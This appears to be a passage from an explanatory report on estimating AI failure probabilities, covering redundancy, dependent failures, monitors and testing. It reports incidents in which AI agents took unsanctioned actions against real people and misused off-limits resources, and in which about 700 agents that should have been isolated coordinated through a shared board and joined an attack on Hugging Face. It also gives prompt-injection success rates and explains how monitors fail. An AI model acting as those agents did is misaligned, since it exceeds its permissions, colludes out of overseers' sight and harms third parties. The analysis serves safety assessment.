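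With long intervals between tests, the accident rate in these simulations first rose with the demand rate, then fell and rose again. It fell because more frequent demands revealed the failure of one channel before the other had time to fail. In one of the paper's settings, engineers test the channels ten times per average channel lifetime, and a repair takes 1/200 of that lifetime. By the paper's formulas, both channels are down for about 0.42% of demands when demands are rare, but for only 0.0025% when demands are very frequent and the system stays in use during repairs.

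Eisinger and colleagues stress that this benefit depends on recording each demand and checking every component afterwards. If two classifiers screen the same messages and either can block one, a blocked message shows only that at least one classifier is working. The operator has to log both verdicts to learn whether one of them has failed.

### Both kinds of failure in one formal model

When a system has many interacting parts, engineers can use a computer to combine the two measures. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Güdemann and Ortmeier, 2010) models a system as a set of state machines that all step at the same time, for instance every ten milliseconds. Each way a component can fail has its own machine with two states, failed and not failed.

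For a failure in time, this machine can move to the failed state at any step, with a chance of about λΔt if each step lasts Δt. The steps approximate a Poisson process, just as the short slices of time did earlier. If λ is 0.01 per hour and each step lasts one second, the chance of failure by any given time differs from the Poisson formula by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

For a failure on demand, the machine can move to the failed state only at a step when a demand occurs, and it then does so with probability p. In the worked example, a year has 31.5 million one-second steps but only 36,500 dangerous requests. If the model applied the classifier's miss probability of 1 in 1,000 at every step, it would predict about 31,500 misses a year instead of 36.5.

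A demand also creates a timing problem, because the system and the failure machine step together and the model can't represent whether the demand succeeded until both have moved. Güdemann and Ortmeier add an intermediate state that stands for either outcome until the failure machine's state determines which one occurred. They argue that failures on demand are hard to include correctly in continuous-time models, and that the continuous-time approaches they reviewed used only failure rates.

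One demonstration of the method uses a system with two sensors, a main processor, a backup processor and a monitor that activates the backup when needed. The backup fails to start on one activation in 10,000, and each other kind of failure occurs at a rate of 0.01 per hour. PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities for such models, calculated a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of losing the output within an hour.

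This result is surprisingly small. If the main processor stayed down after a failure, the demand rate on the backup would be 0.01 per hour, and multiplying by 1 in 10,000 would give 10⁻⁶ per hour for this combination of failures alone. The model's result is probably lower because its failures can disappear within a few steps. A formal model avoids errors in combining the inputs, but its output still depends on assumptions such as how long a failure lasts, so it is useful to check the output against a rough product of δ and p.

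### Targets for machine-learning components

Existing standards set no numerical targets for software, but *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) argues that components based on machine learning should have them. Such components are likely to contain faults that developers can't remove, and testers can estimate how often those faults will cause a failure. Engineers can derive each component's target from the one IEC 61508 sets for the whole safety function, whether a rate or a probability, by tracing an accident back to the component failures that could cause it.

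Their example is a component that recognises stop signs. It may miss a sign without warning the rest of the car with a probability of at most 0.002. Tests of the component must show a lower or higher miss probability depending on what else the argument takes into account:

| What the argument takes into account | Highest miss probability the tests may show |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.0020 |
| Also use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
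| Also a runtime check that catches 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| Also a location check that notices when the car leaves Germany | 0.0025 |
| Also wrong labels on 0.1% of the test pictures | 0.0015 |

In the second row, Kläs and colleagues assume that the car is outside the conditions it was built for in 0.05% of cases, and that the component always fails in those cases. The calculation has the same form as the one for a classifier that is sometimes down, with use outside the intended conditions in place of the outage. They admit that statistics alone can rarely supply the 0.05% figure, so it rests partly on expert judgement. In the last row, they assume that every wrong label hides a miss.

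The target is still a probability per stop sign. A car that passed 500 stop signs a year (an invented figure) could miss one a year without warning and meet the target. How often a missed sign leads to a crash depends on other traffic and on whether another system, such as a map, includes the sign.

### From a benchmark score to yearly harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review of 210 benchmarks discussed earlier, extends its weighting by real use to whole populations. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that resulted in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the required standard 12.5% of the time. But the paper's measure of potential harm is about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because it estimates that 59% of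 the relevant use goes to OpenAI's chatbot and 3% to Anthropic's. The measure also includes the severity of each scenario and how far the response fell short, but it does not count teenagers who came to harm.

The same paper uses a benchmark score to estimate what copyright lawsuits might cost a service that runs GPT-4 Turbo and has 1,000 users a day. Copyright infringement is far from the worst danger of AI, but court records provide figures for it that are missing for most other harms.

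| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Requests per year | 3.65 million |
| Share that are jailbreaks seeking copyrighted text | 1% |
| Share of those that succeed, from the benchmark HarmBench | 0.6% |
| Chance that a success leads to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% |
| Damages per case | $31,591 |

The first three factors give 219 successful attempts a year, and the fourth reduces these to 0.44 legal cases. Multiplying by the damages gives about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power or half-power of ten and report about $10,000. They present this figure as an illustration of the method, not a forecast.

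The benchmark score is the best supported of the factors that describe the model's failures and their consequences. Nobody knows what share of jailbreaks concern copyright, so the paper uses the share of all messages in WildChat that match well-known jailbreak patterns. If only one jailbreak in 20 concerned copyright (an invented figure), the estimate would be 20 times too high. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out requests for paywalled articles made without a jailbreak.

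The estimated chance of a lawsuit is also doubtful. Yu and colleagues get 0.2% by dividing the 3,944 copyright cases filed in US federal courts each year by roughly two million takedown notices. But people send takedown notices only after finding a copy. Most chatbot answers are private, so the chance that one leads to a lawsuit is probably much lower.

Damages vary even more, from $345 to $2.9 million in the paper's range, and $31,591 is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. An expected cost requires the mean, which a few very large awards can raise far above that midpoint. If the awards followed a lognormal distribution with this spread, their mean would be roughly $400,000, about 13 times the midpoint. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether $10,000 is too high or too low.

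Yu and colleagues cite Roel Dobbe's argument that such calculations may not suit AI because its failures emerge from interactions between people, organisations and technology, rather than from components that break at random. They reply that this is true of every complex system, including nuclear plants and aircraft, and that engineers in those fields use risk estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk.

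The reply is strongest for comparisons between risks that share the same uncertain factors. In the worked example, misses by the running classifier cause 4.4 times as much expected harm as outages. The total of 0.0055 a year depends heavily on how many requests are dangerous and how often a dangerous request leads to harm, but both factors cancel out of the ratio, provided that requests in an outage are no more harmful than the others.

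## Failures that depend on one another

For a given p, dependence between failures can greatly change the chance of having any, or of having a hundred, without changing their expected number. In this section, a request is a single message, and an agent's run is a whole task.

### One fault behind every request

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 1% chance of having a certain fault. A model with the fault fails at random on one request in 10,000, and a model without it never fails. The average p is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, so the expected number of failures in a million requests is one.

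If those failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63%. But all the requests go to the same model. There is a 99% chance that it has no fault and no requests fail, and a 1% chance that it has a fault and about a hundred fail.

| In a million requests | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 10 |
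| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of at least ten | 1 in 9 million | 1% |

Assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one failure by a factor of 63 and understates the chance of ten or more by a factor of about 90,000. Errors this large arise when there are enough requests that a faulty model is likely to fail repeatedly. In 1,000 requests, a faulty model would probably fail once or not at all, and the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% with or without that assumption.

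Whether the difference matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure gives one person a wrong dose of medicine, the expected harm is the same in both columns. If a single failure can do all the damage, as when someone publishes a recipe for a poison, assuming independence is cautious. Assuming independence is dangerous when several failures together do more harm than the same failures would separately. For example, a hospital may cope with one poisoned patient but not with a hundred in the same week. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm would be 2 units with independent failures and 101 with the shared fault.

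The 1% chance in this example applies to each version of the model, not to each request or year. If the company used the same version for five years, the chance of any failure would stay at about 1%. If it released a new version every year, each with its own 1% chance of a fault, the chance over five years would be 4.9%. Calculating a yearly figure therefore requires a forecast of how often the developer will replace the model.

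### Identical copies and shared servers

When a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, all of them have the same weights. A second pump protects a factory because two pumps seldom wear out on the same day, but a second copy of a model has every fault of the first. A second copy that checks the first copy's work can catch errors caused by random sampling, but it is much less useful against errors that come from what both copies learned.

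Copies also share the servers and software that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models respond worse in August and early September 2025. These were failures of quality rather than safety. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers, this rose to 16% in the worst hour.

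About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong kind of server, a user would have needed to send about 44 messages to have a 30% chance of at least one doing so. But the risk changed over time, and the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same one.

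Stickiness concentrates failures on fewer people. In an invented example, 100 users each send 50 messages, and 1% of messages get bad responses. If the failures are independent, about 39 users get at least one bad response, and most of them get only one. If the failures instead affect whole conversations of ten messages, about five users are affected, and each typically gets ten bad responses in a row.

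The average also hid large differences between services. The bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar case the following spring, when three product changes each degraded a different part of Claude Code's traffic on a different schedule. The model's weights had not changed, so tests of the model alone would have missed the problem. If a classifier runs on the same servers as the model it guards, a bug of this kind could weaken both at once.

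### Repeated attempts by one attacker

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. Anthropic has published success rates for one attempt and for many, which can be used to test the independence assumption behind the Bernoulli formula.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent | Independent attempts that would give the measured success |
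|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% | 8 |

The measurements in the first two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). TechFeed, a technology news site, describes the test as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 without additional safeguards come from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so the rows cannot be used to rank the models. According to Anthropic's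 *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5, that model matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the card reports.

In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than they would if attempts were independent, and the shortfall grew with the number of attempts. This is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. A simple mixture reproduces all three results for Opus 4.5. If no attempt ever works in 37% of situations, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%, then the success rate is 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Real situations surely don't divide so neatly, but differences between them are enough to explain the shortfall. Opus 4.6 varied this much between settings, with all 200 attempts failing in a restricted coding environment.

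In these data, predicting the risk of many attempts from the success rate of one therefore overestimates the risk, which is the safer error. Inferring the success rate of one attempt from the results of many underestimates it. An analyst who knew only that 63% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded within 100 attempts, and assumed independence, would infer a success rate of 1% per attempt. The measured rate was almost five times higher. Measuring the success of whole attacks directly, with a stated number of attempts, avoids both errors, though attackers who learn from each failure may still succeed more often than in the test.

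### Attackers who copy and agents that communicate

A shared fault groups failures together without changing their expected number, but copying a successful attack raises that number. Suppose 1,000 attackers try a chat assistant one after another, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past its safeguards (invented figures). If they work separately, the expected number of successes is 1. If the first to succeed publishes the method and everyone after that uses it, the chance of at least one success stays at 63%, but the expected number of successes rises to about 368.

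The product δ · p is still correct if p includes the copying. But a test that sends each attack to a fresh session, with no contact between attackers, measures only the 1 in 1,000.

Agents can also pass things on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cyber security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, with internet access for the agents and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm.

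The 19 actions in 122 runs average 0.156 per run. If the actions had been independent and equally likely in every run, the Poisson formula would give each run a probability of 1 − e^(−0.156), or 14.4%, of containing at least one. About 18 of the 122 runs would then have contained an action, but only ten did.

Some of this gap comes from mixing models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 actions in 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other models for none. Applying the Poisson formula to each model separately lowers the prediction, but only to about 16 runs. Models also differed widely in another test, reported in the Brazilian news article *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (Exame, 2026). Mythos 5 misused off-limits resources in 25.8% of scenarios, and several newer Claude models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%.

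Mythos 5's 17 actions fell in nine of the 43 runs. If the actions were scattered at random, they would fall in nine or fewer runs only about once in 3,000 tries. Some clustering would be likely even among agents with no contact, because the runs differed. AISI used two test networks, and some prompts contained mistakes that made the task seem impossible. But AISI also found direct links between the actions. Most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

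A much larger case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that an evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents that should have been isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

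If there were 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", the 700 that took part would be 3.5% of them. If the agents acted independently, the number taking part in a repeat of the same evaluation would nearly always be between 600 and 800. But these agents influenced one another. Nine of the 30 runs that METR sampled included assignments that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. In a repeat, the number might be zero if no message board appeared, or several thousand if more agents found the board.

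It makes more sense to count the attack as one episode with about 700 participants than as 700 failures. The safety case would then need the rate of such episodes and the distribution of their sizes. It would also need a separate estimate of harm, because METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

### Two layers and the same hard demand

Developers often add a second layer of protection, such as a classifier behind a model trained to refuse. If layer A fails on a share p_A of demands and layer B on a share p_B, both fail on a share p_A × p_B only if their failures are independent. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) warn against assuming this. Careful experiments have shown that programs built differently for the same job still tend to fail on the same inputs, so two programs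 that each fail once in 1,000 demands will generally fail together more often than once in a million.

The reason is that some demands are hard for both. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that each layer fails on demand x, and let Q(x) now be the probability that the next demand is x. If nothing but the demand links the layers, the chance that both fail is:

Σ Q(x) · θ_A(x) · θ_B(x) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

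The covariance is the average of (θ_A(x) − p_A) · (θ_B(x) − p_B) over all demands. It is positive if both layers tend to be more likely to fail on the same demands. Every term in the formula is a probability per demand.

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of dangerous messages are easy and each layer misses 1 in 1,000 of them, while 10% are hard and each layer misses 1 in 10. Each layer then misses 1.09% of all dangerous messages. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives 0.012%, but the covariance adds 0.088%, so both layers miss 0.10% of dangerous messages. With the 36,500 dangerous requests a year from the earlier example, that is about 37 misses a year instead of four.

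The covariance can also be negative. If layers A and B are each strong where the other is weak, the probability that both miss is lower than the product of their individual miss probabilities. Adding a mediocre layer with different weaknesses can therefore be better than adding an excellent one with the same weaknesses.

A tester who measures how often layer B misses what gets past layer A needs neither p_B nor the covariance. VentureBeat reports that single prompt injection attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without additional safeguards and 2.09% with them. The safeguards therefore missed about 30% of the attacks that beat the model, though this is approximate because the attacks came from a program that adapts to the defences it faces. The benefit can also shrink with repeated attempts. After 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface,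 safeguards lowered the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%, so attackers still got through in 73% of the cases where they would have beaten the model without safeguards.

### A second layer that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to still multiply probabilities when the second layer is simple enough that it may have no design faults. One of them had helped to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main shutdown system had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and its roughly 100,000 lines of code were too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might plausibly have none.

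Littlewood and Rushby call such a layer "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let q be the probability that it is not perfect. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Both layers can fail together only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about B and does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A and q are known, learning that A failed on this demand says nothing more about it.
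4. The chance that both fail on a demand is therefore at most p_A · q.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) add a second urn to the urn model in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. This urn holds a ball for every program that a team might have written for the job, and someone draws from it only once.

Because of that single draw, the product behaves like the shared fault at the start of this section. With p_A = 0.001, q = 0.01 and 36,500 demands a year, the expected number of joint failures is at most 0.37 a year. But in the worst case allowed by step 2, there is a 99% chance of no joint failures and a 1% chance of about 37 every year until someone finds the fault.

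Assessors don't know p_A and q exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in testing, they may wonder whether the designers of both layers misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby absorb this into a third number, C, the probability that a common fault defeats both layers. They assume that such a fault makes both fail on every demand, which gives the bound:

C + p_A · q

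Here p_A and q are the assessors' best estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Lowering p_A and q to 10⁻⁴ each would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no value below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so C soon limits how low a total the argument can support.

Littlewood and Rushby also describe a method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that doesn't need C to account for connected doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that q is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸. The two bounds multiply to 10⁻⁸, and the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most 15% doubt about the result.

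Mixing up the units can make the calculation badly wrong. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, gives the British limit as 10⁻⁵ per operating hour but then uses it in the per-demand formula. For a system with one demand a year, 10⁻⁵ per demand is 10⁻⁵ per year, but 10⁻⁵ per hour is 0.088 per year, 8,760 times as much.

### Monitors for systems that run all the time

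An agent that maintains servers doesn't wait for demands. Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to such systems, in which a complex component does the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if it becomes unsafe. If the working component fails dangerously at rate λ_A and the monitor is imperfect with probability q, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most:

M + λ_A · q

M is the rate of undetected failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. The formula multiplies a failure rate by a probability that involves neither requests nor time, so the result is also a failure rate.

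| Term | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| p_A | Chance that layer A fails on a random demand | Probability per demand |
| q | Chance that the second layer or monitor has any critical fault | Probability, counted once per design |
| C | Chance that a common fault defeats both layers | Probability, counted once; added per demand because both layers then fail on every demand |
| δ · (C + p_A · q) | Limit on joint failures for a system with demands | Failures per year, if δ is in demands per year |
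| λ_A | Rate of dangerous failures of the working component | Failures per hour |
| M | Rate of undetected failures from shared parts | Failures per hour |
| M + λ_A · q | Limit on undetected failures for a monitored system | Failures per hour |

In an invented example, an agent takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and M is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The limit is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one undetected dangerous action per century of continuous running.

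Shared parts can undermine this result. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had a separate monitor for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers was still producing correct commands but could no longer send them to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers had tied the alarm to the main computers to avoid false alarms.

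False alarms need a separate estimate, which is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, times its false alarm rate if it is, plus a term for shared parts. For an AI agent, a false alarm usually just stops useful work, which is a failure of helpfulness, but it can be dangerous. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor classified the aircraft's real, rapid rolling as implausible and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover from a stall.

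### Which AI safeguards could qualify

A classifier that screens messages can't count as "possibly perfect". A single known miss proves it imperfect, so q is 1 and the limit p_A · q is no better than p_A alone. Its developer couldn't prove it perfect either, because nobody has an exact specification of a dangerous question.

Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement to "quasi-perfect", meaning that the second layer fails on less than some tiny share ε (epsilon) of demands. Their bound is ε · (1 − q) + p_A · q, where q is now the probability that the layer is not even quasi-perfect. For a reactor that needs its protection system about 100 times in 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives 99% confidence of no failure in that time. A chat assistant with 36,500 dangerous requests a year would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the same confidence over a single year. An easier ε, such as the 0.001 that a good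 classifier might reach, doesn't help much, because the first term is then already about 0.001 and the bound gives almost no credit for the other layer.

Simple limits on what an agent can do are better candidates. Exame describes how Anthropic uses infrastructure to restrict the files and network connections available to Claude Code, rather than relying on the model to follow instructions. A rule such as "this agent cannot write to the backup server" has an exact meaning, and engineers could keep the code that enforces it small and prove it correct. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for software that has been very thoroughly verified.

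The cautious second step also suits AI agents well. An agent that keeps searching for a flaw in the rule may find one, but the bound is already calculated as if any flaw lets every dangerous action through. The bound doesn't cover an agent that can switch the rule off or change its settings, so that risk would have to go into C or M. It also doesn't cover downtime, because Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures, so the safety case must add the rule's unavailability separately.

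It is harder to ensure that the rule forbids the right things. Permission to connect to a website covers everything the agent might do there, good or bad. Even a flawless network control would have let the agents' connections through in AISI's tests, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the match between a monitored property and the danger it stands for varies from one demand to another, so assessors have to measure it as a reliability and can't claim perfection for it.

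If the rule forbids a share f of an agent's dangerous actions, the remaining rate of dangerous actions is at most λ_A · [(1 − f) + f · q], before adding M. With f at 90% and q at 1 in 1,000, the rule reduces the rate about tenfold, and a proof that brought q to zero would barely improve on that.

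## What testing and operating experience can show

In a safety case, a developer often has to claim a failure probability so low that its tests reveal no failures. The developer then has to judge how strongly a record without failures supports that claim. In this section, a request is a single message, a demand is a dangerous message that a safeguard should block, and p is the chance that the safeguard fails on a demand.

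### Test sizes when nothing fails

If p were exactly 0.001, a safeguard would pass n independent tests with probability 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. A worse safeguard would pass even less often. A developer who sees no failure in 2,995 tests can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that p is at most 0.001. For other small values of p, the number of tests needed is about 3/p, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. The same reasoning with e^(−λt) gives the failure-free operating time needed to claim that a failure rate is at most λ.

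| Claim | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.01 | 299 demands | 459 demands |
| p ≤ 0.001 | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| p ≤ 0.0001 | 29,956 demands | 46,050 demands |
| p ≤ one in a million | about 3.0 million demands | about 4.6 million demands |
| λ ≤ 0.001 a year | about 3,000 system-years | about 4,600 system-years |

In classical statistics, such a claim means that software worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed before testing.

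Even a safeguard with a p of 0.0005, half the limit, would pass all 2,995 tests only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing them all, it would need a p of about 1/28 of the limit. A developer who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 tests to support the same claim.

### Adding up parallel copies

A company could accumulate 3,000 years of operating time by running 3,000 copies of an agent for a year or 36,000 copies for a month. Adding up their time is valid only if the hazard rate is constant, as explained earlier, and all the copies run the same version on separately drawn tasks. The copies share every fault of the model, but this doesn't matter because the aim is to measure the failure rate of that one design, and each copy tests it on different work. If all the copies received the same tasks, the results would show little beyond the random variation in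 their answers.

A company cannot add up operating time across copies to estimate the rate of failures that affect all of them at once, such as those caused by a bad configuration change or a new jailbreak. Running 3,000 copies for one year provides only one year of evidence about these failures. If none occurs in that year, the company can claim at 95% confidence only that they happen at most three times a year.

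The target and the evidence must also use the same unit. Suppose a company will run 10,000 copies and accepts 0.001 failures a year from all of them together. Each copy may then fail 10⁻⁷ times a year, and showing this takes 30 million copy-years, or 3,000 years with all 10,000 copies running. Parallel testing saves calendar time only if the test runs many more copies than the deployment.

### Two arguments from 1993

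Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long failure-free run says about the future. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. If the prior belief follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, the chance of a further time t without failure, after a time t₀ without any, is:

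[(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]^a

For an assessor who starts with no information, they reduce this to t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours first, and a 95% chance of a failure-free year requires observing 19 failure-free years.

A strong prior belief in a system's reliability reduces the testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could justify one. A good record with earlier products does not help much. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or 92%. Even this figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure similarity for software.

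Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini cite tests of a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold over that stretch, while reliability improved less than fourfold. Testers tend to find first the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it removes less risk.

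Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, starting from failures per input. They applied the Bernoulli formula to the number of inputs a program receives in a given time. For a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure on a ten-hour flight requires a failure probability p of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, so even testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

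They also found an exception. Testing becomes feasible if a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run each input quickly. With a tenth of a second per test and the same 10⁻⁹ target, the expected test time falls with the rate of real inputs:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time until a failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
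| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli set this exception aside because their subject was real-time control, where slow systems usually also take longer to process each input. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, later argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

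### What cheap automated testing changes

A classifier that guards a chat assistant fits Butler and Finelli's exception. In the earlier worked example, it faced 36,500 dangerous requests a year. If one copy takes a tenth of a second per message, it can process three million test messages in about 83 hours, which is as many demands as it would meet in 82 years of use. So the number of demands, which made testing hopeless for flight software, is not the main obstacle to claiming a p of one in a million for the classifier.

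The obstacle is finding three million suitable messages. Both 1993 papers require tests that represent real use, but 82 years' worth of real dangerous requests does not exist. The developer has to generate most of the messages, usually by having another model reword known examples, and must then argue that they resemble what real attackers will send.

Someone also has to judge the answers, which Butler and Finelli noted can take longer than running the program. An automated judge removes most of this work but adds its own errors. If it misses a random 10% of failures, the developer needs only about 3,330 clean tests instead of 2,995. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it. If it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, people would have 30,000 answers to read after three million tests.

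Failures that depend on calendar time don't appear any sooner when tests run faster. A weekend of tests can't show how often the classifier's server will go down in a year, or how soon someone will invent a new kind of jailbreak. Fast testing also helps less with agents than with classifiers, because a task that takes a week in use may also take a week in a test.

### Starting from a partial belief

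A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible value of p, which few assessors could honestly supply. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao credit to Bishop and colleagues, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

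Before any tests the worst case is easy to find. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that p is at most y. The worst distribution puts the confident part at p = y, the highest value allowed, and the doubtful part at p = 1, a safeguard that always fails. The chance of failure on a random demand is then at most:

x · 1 + (1 − x) · y = x + y − xy

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, this is 0.051, about 50 times the limit that the assessor was 95% confident in. When the safety case multiplies p by a demand rate, as in the earlier worked example, using 0.051 instead of 0.001 would raise the expected number of misses from 36.5 to about 1,860 a year. An assessor who wants an expected p of 0.001 would need something like 99.95% confidence in a limit of 0.0005.

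A safeguard that always fails would reveal itself at the first test, so even a few clean tests make the worst case much milder. The doubtful part then does most damage at a p low enough to have survived the tests. The table gives the worst case for the same belief after n failure-free tests:

| Failure-free tests after forming the belief | Highest expected p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.0028 |
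| 100 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00102 |

The result approaches 0.001 but never falls below it, because the stated belief allows p to be exactly 0.001. To claim a lower value, the assessor has to justify a stronger belief, such as some confidence in a limit below 0.001. The tests must also be new, so an assessor whose 95% confidence came from 2,995 failure-free tests cannot count them again in this table.

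### Neural networks and misclassification per input

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) builds a safety case around this method. Evidence from developing the network supports an initial belief about p, which failure-free operation then strengthens. This evidence can include mathematical checks that small changes to an input do not alter the output. The initial belief can be expressed as a limit on the average p, confidence that p is below a particular limit, confidence that p is zero, or a chance of passing a given number of tests. The system might start work under restrictions that its operator relaxes as confidence grows.

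The difficulty is turning development evidence into a number. In their 2021 work on image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues estimate the probability of misclassification per input, which is p for a classifier whose failure is a wrong label. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often the classifier gives a wrong label within each cell.
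3. Estimate from real data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
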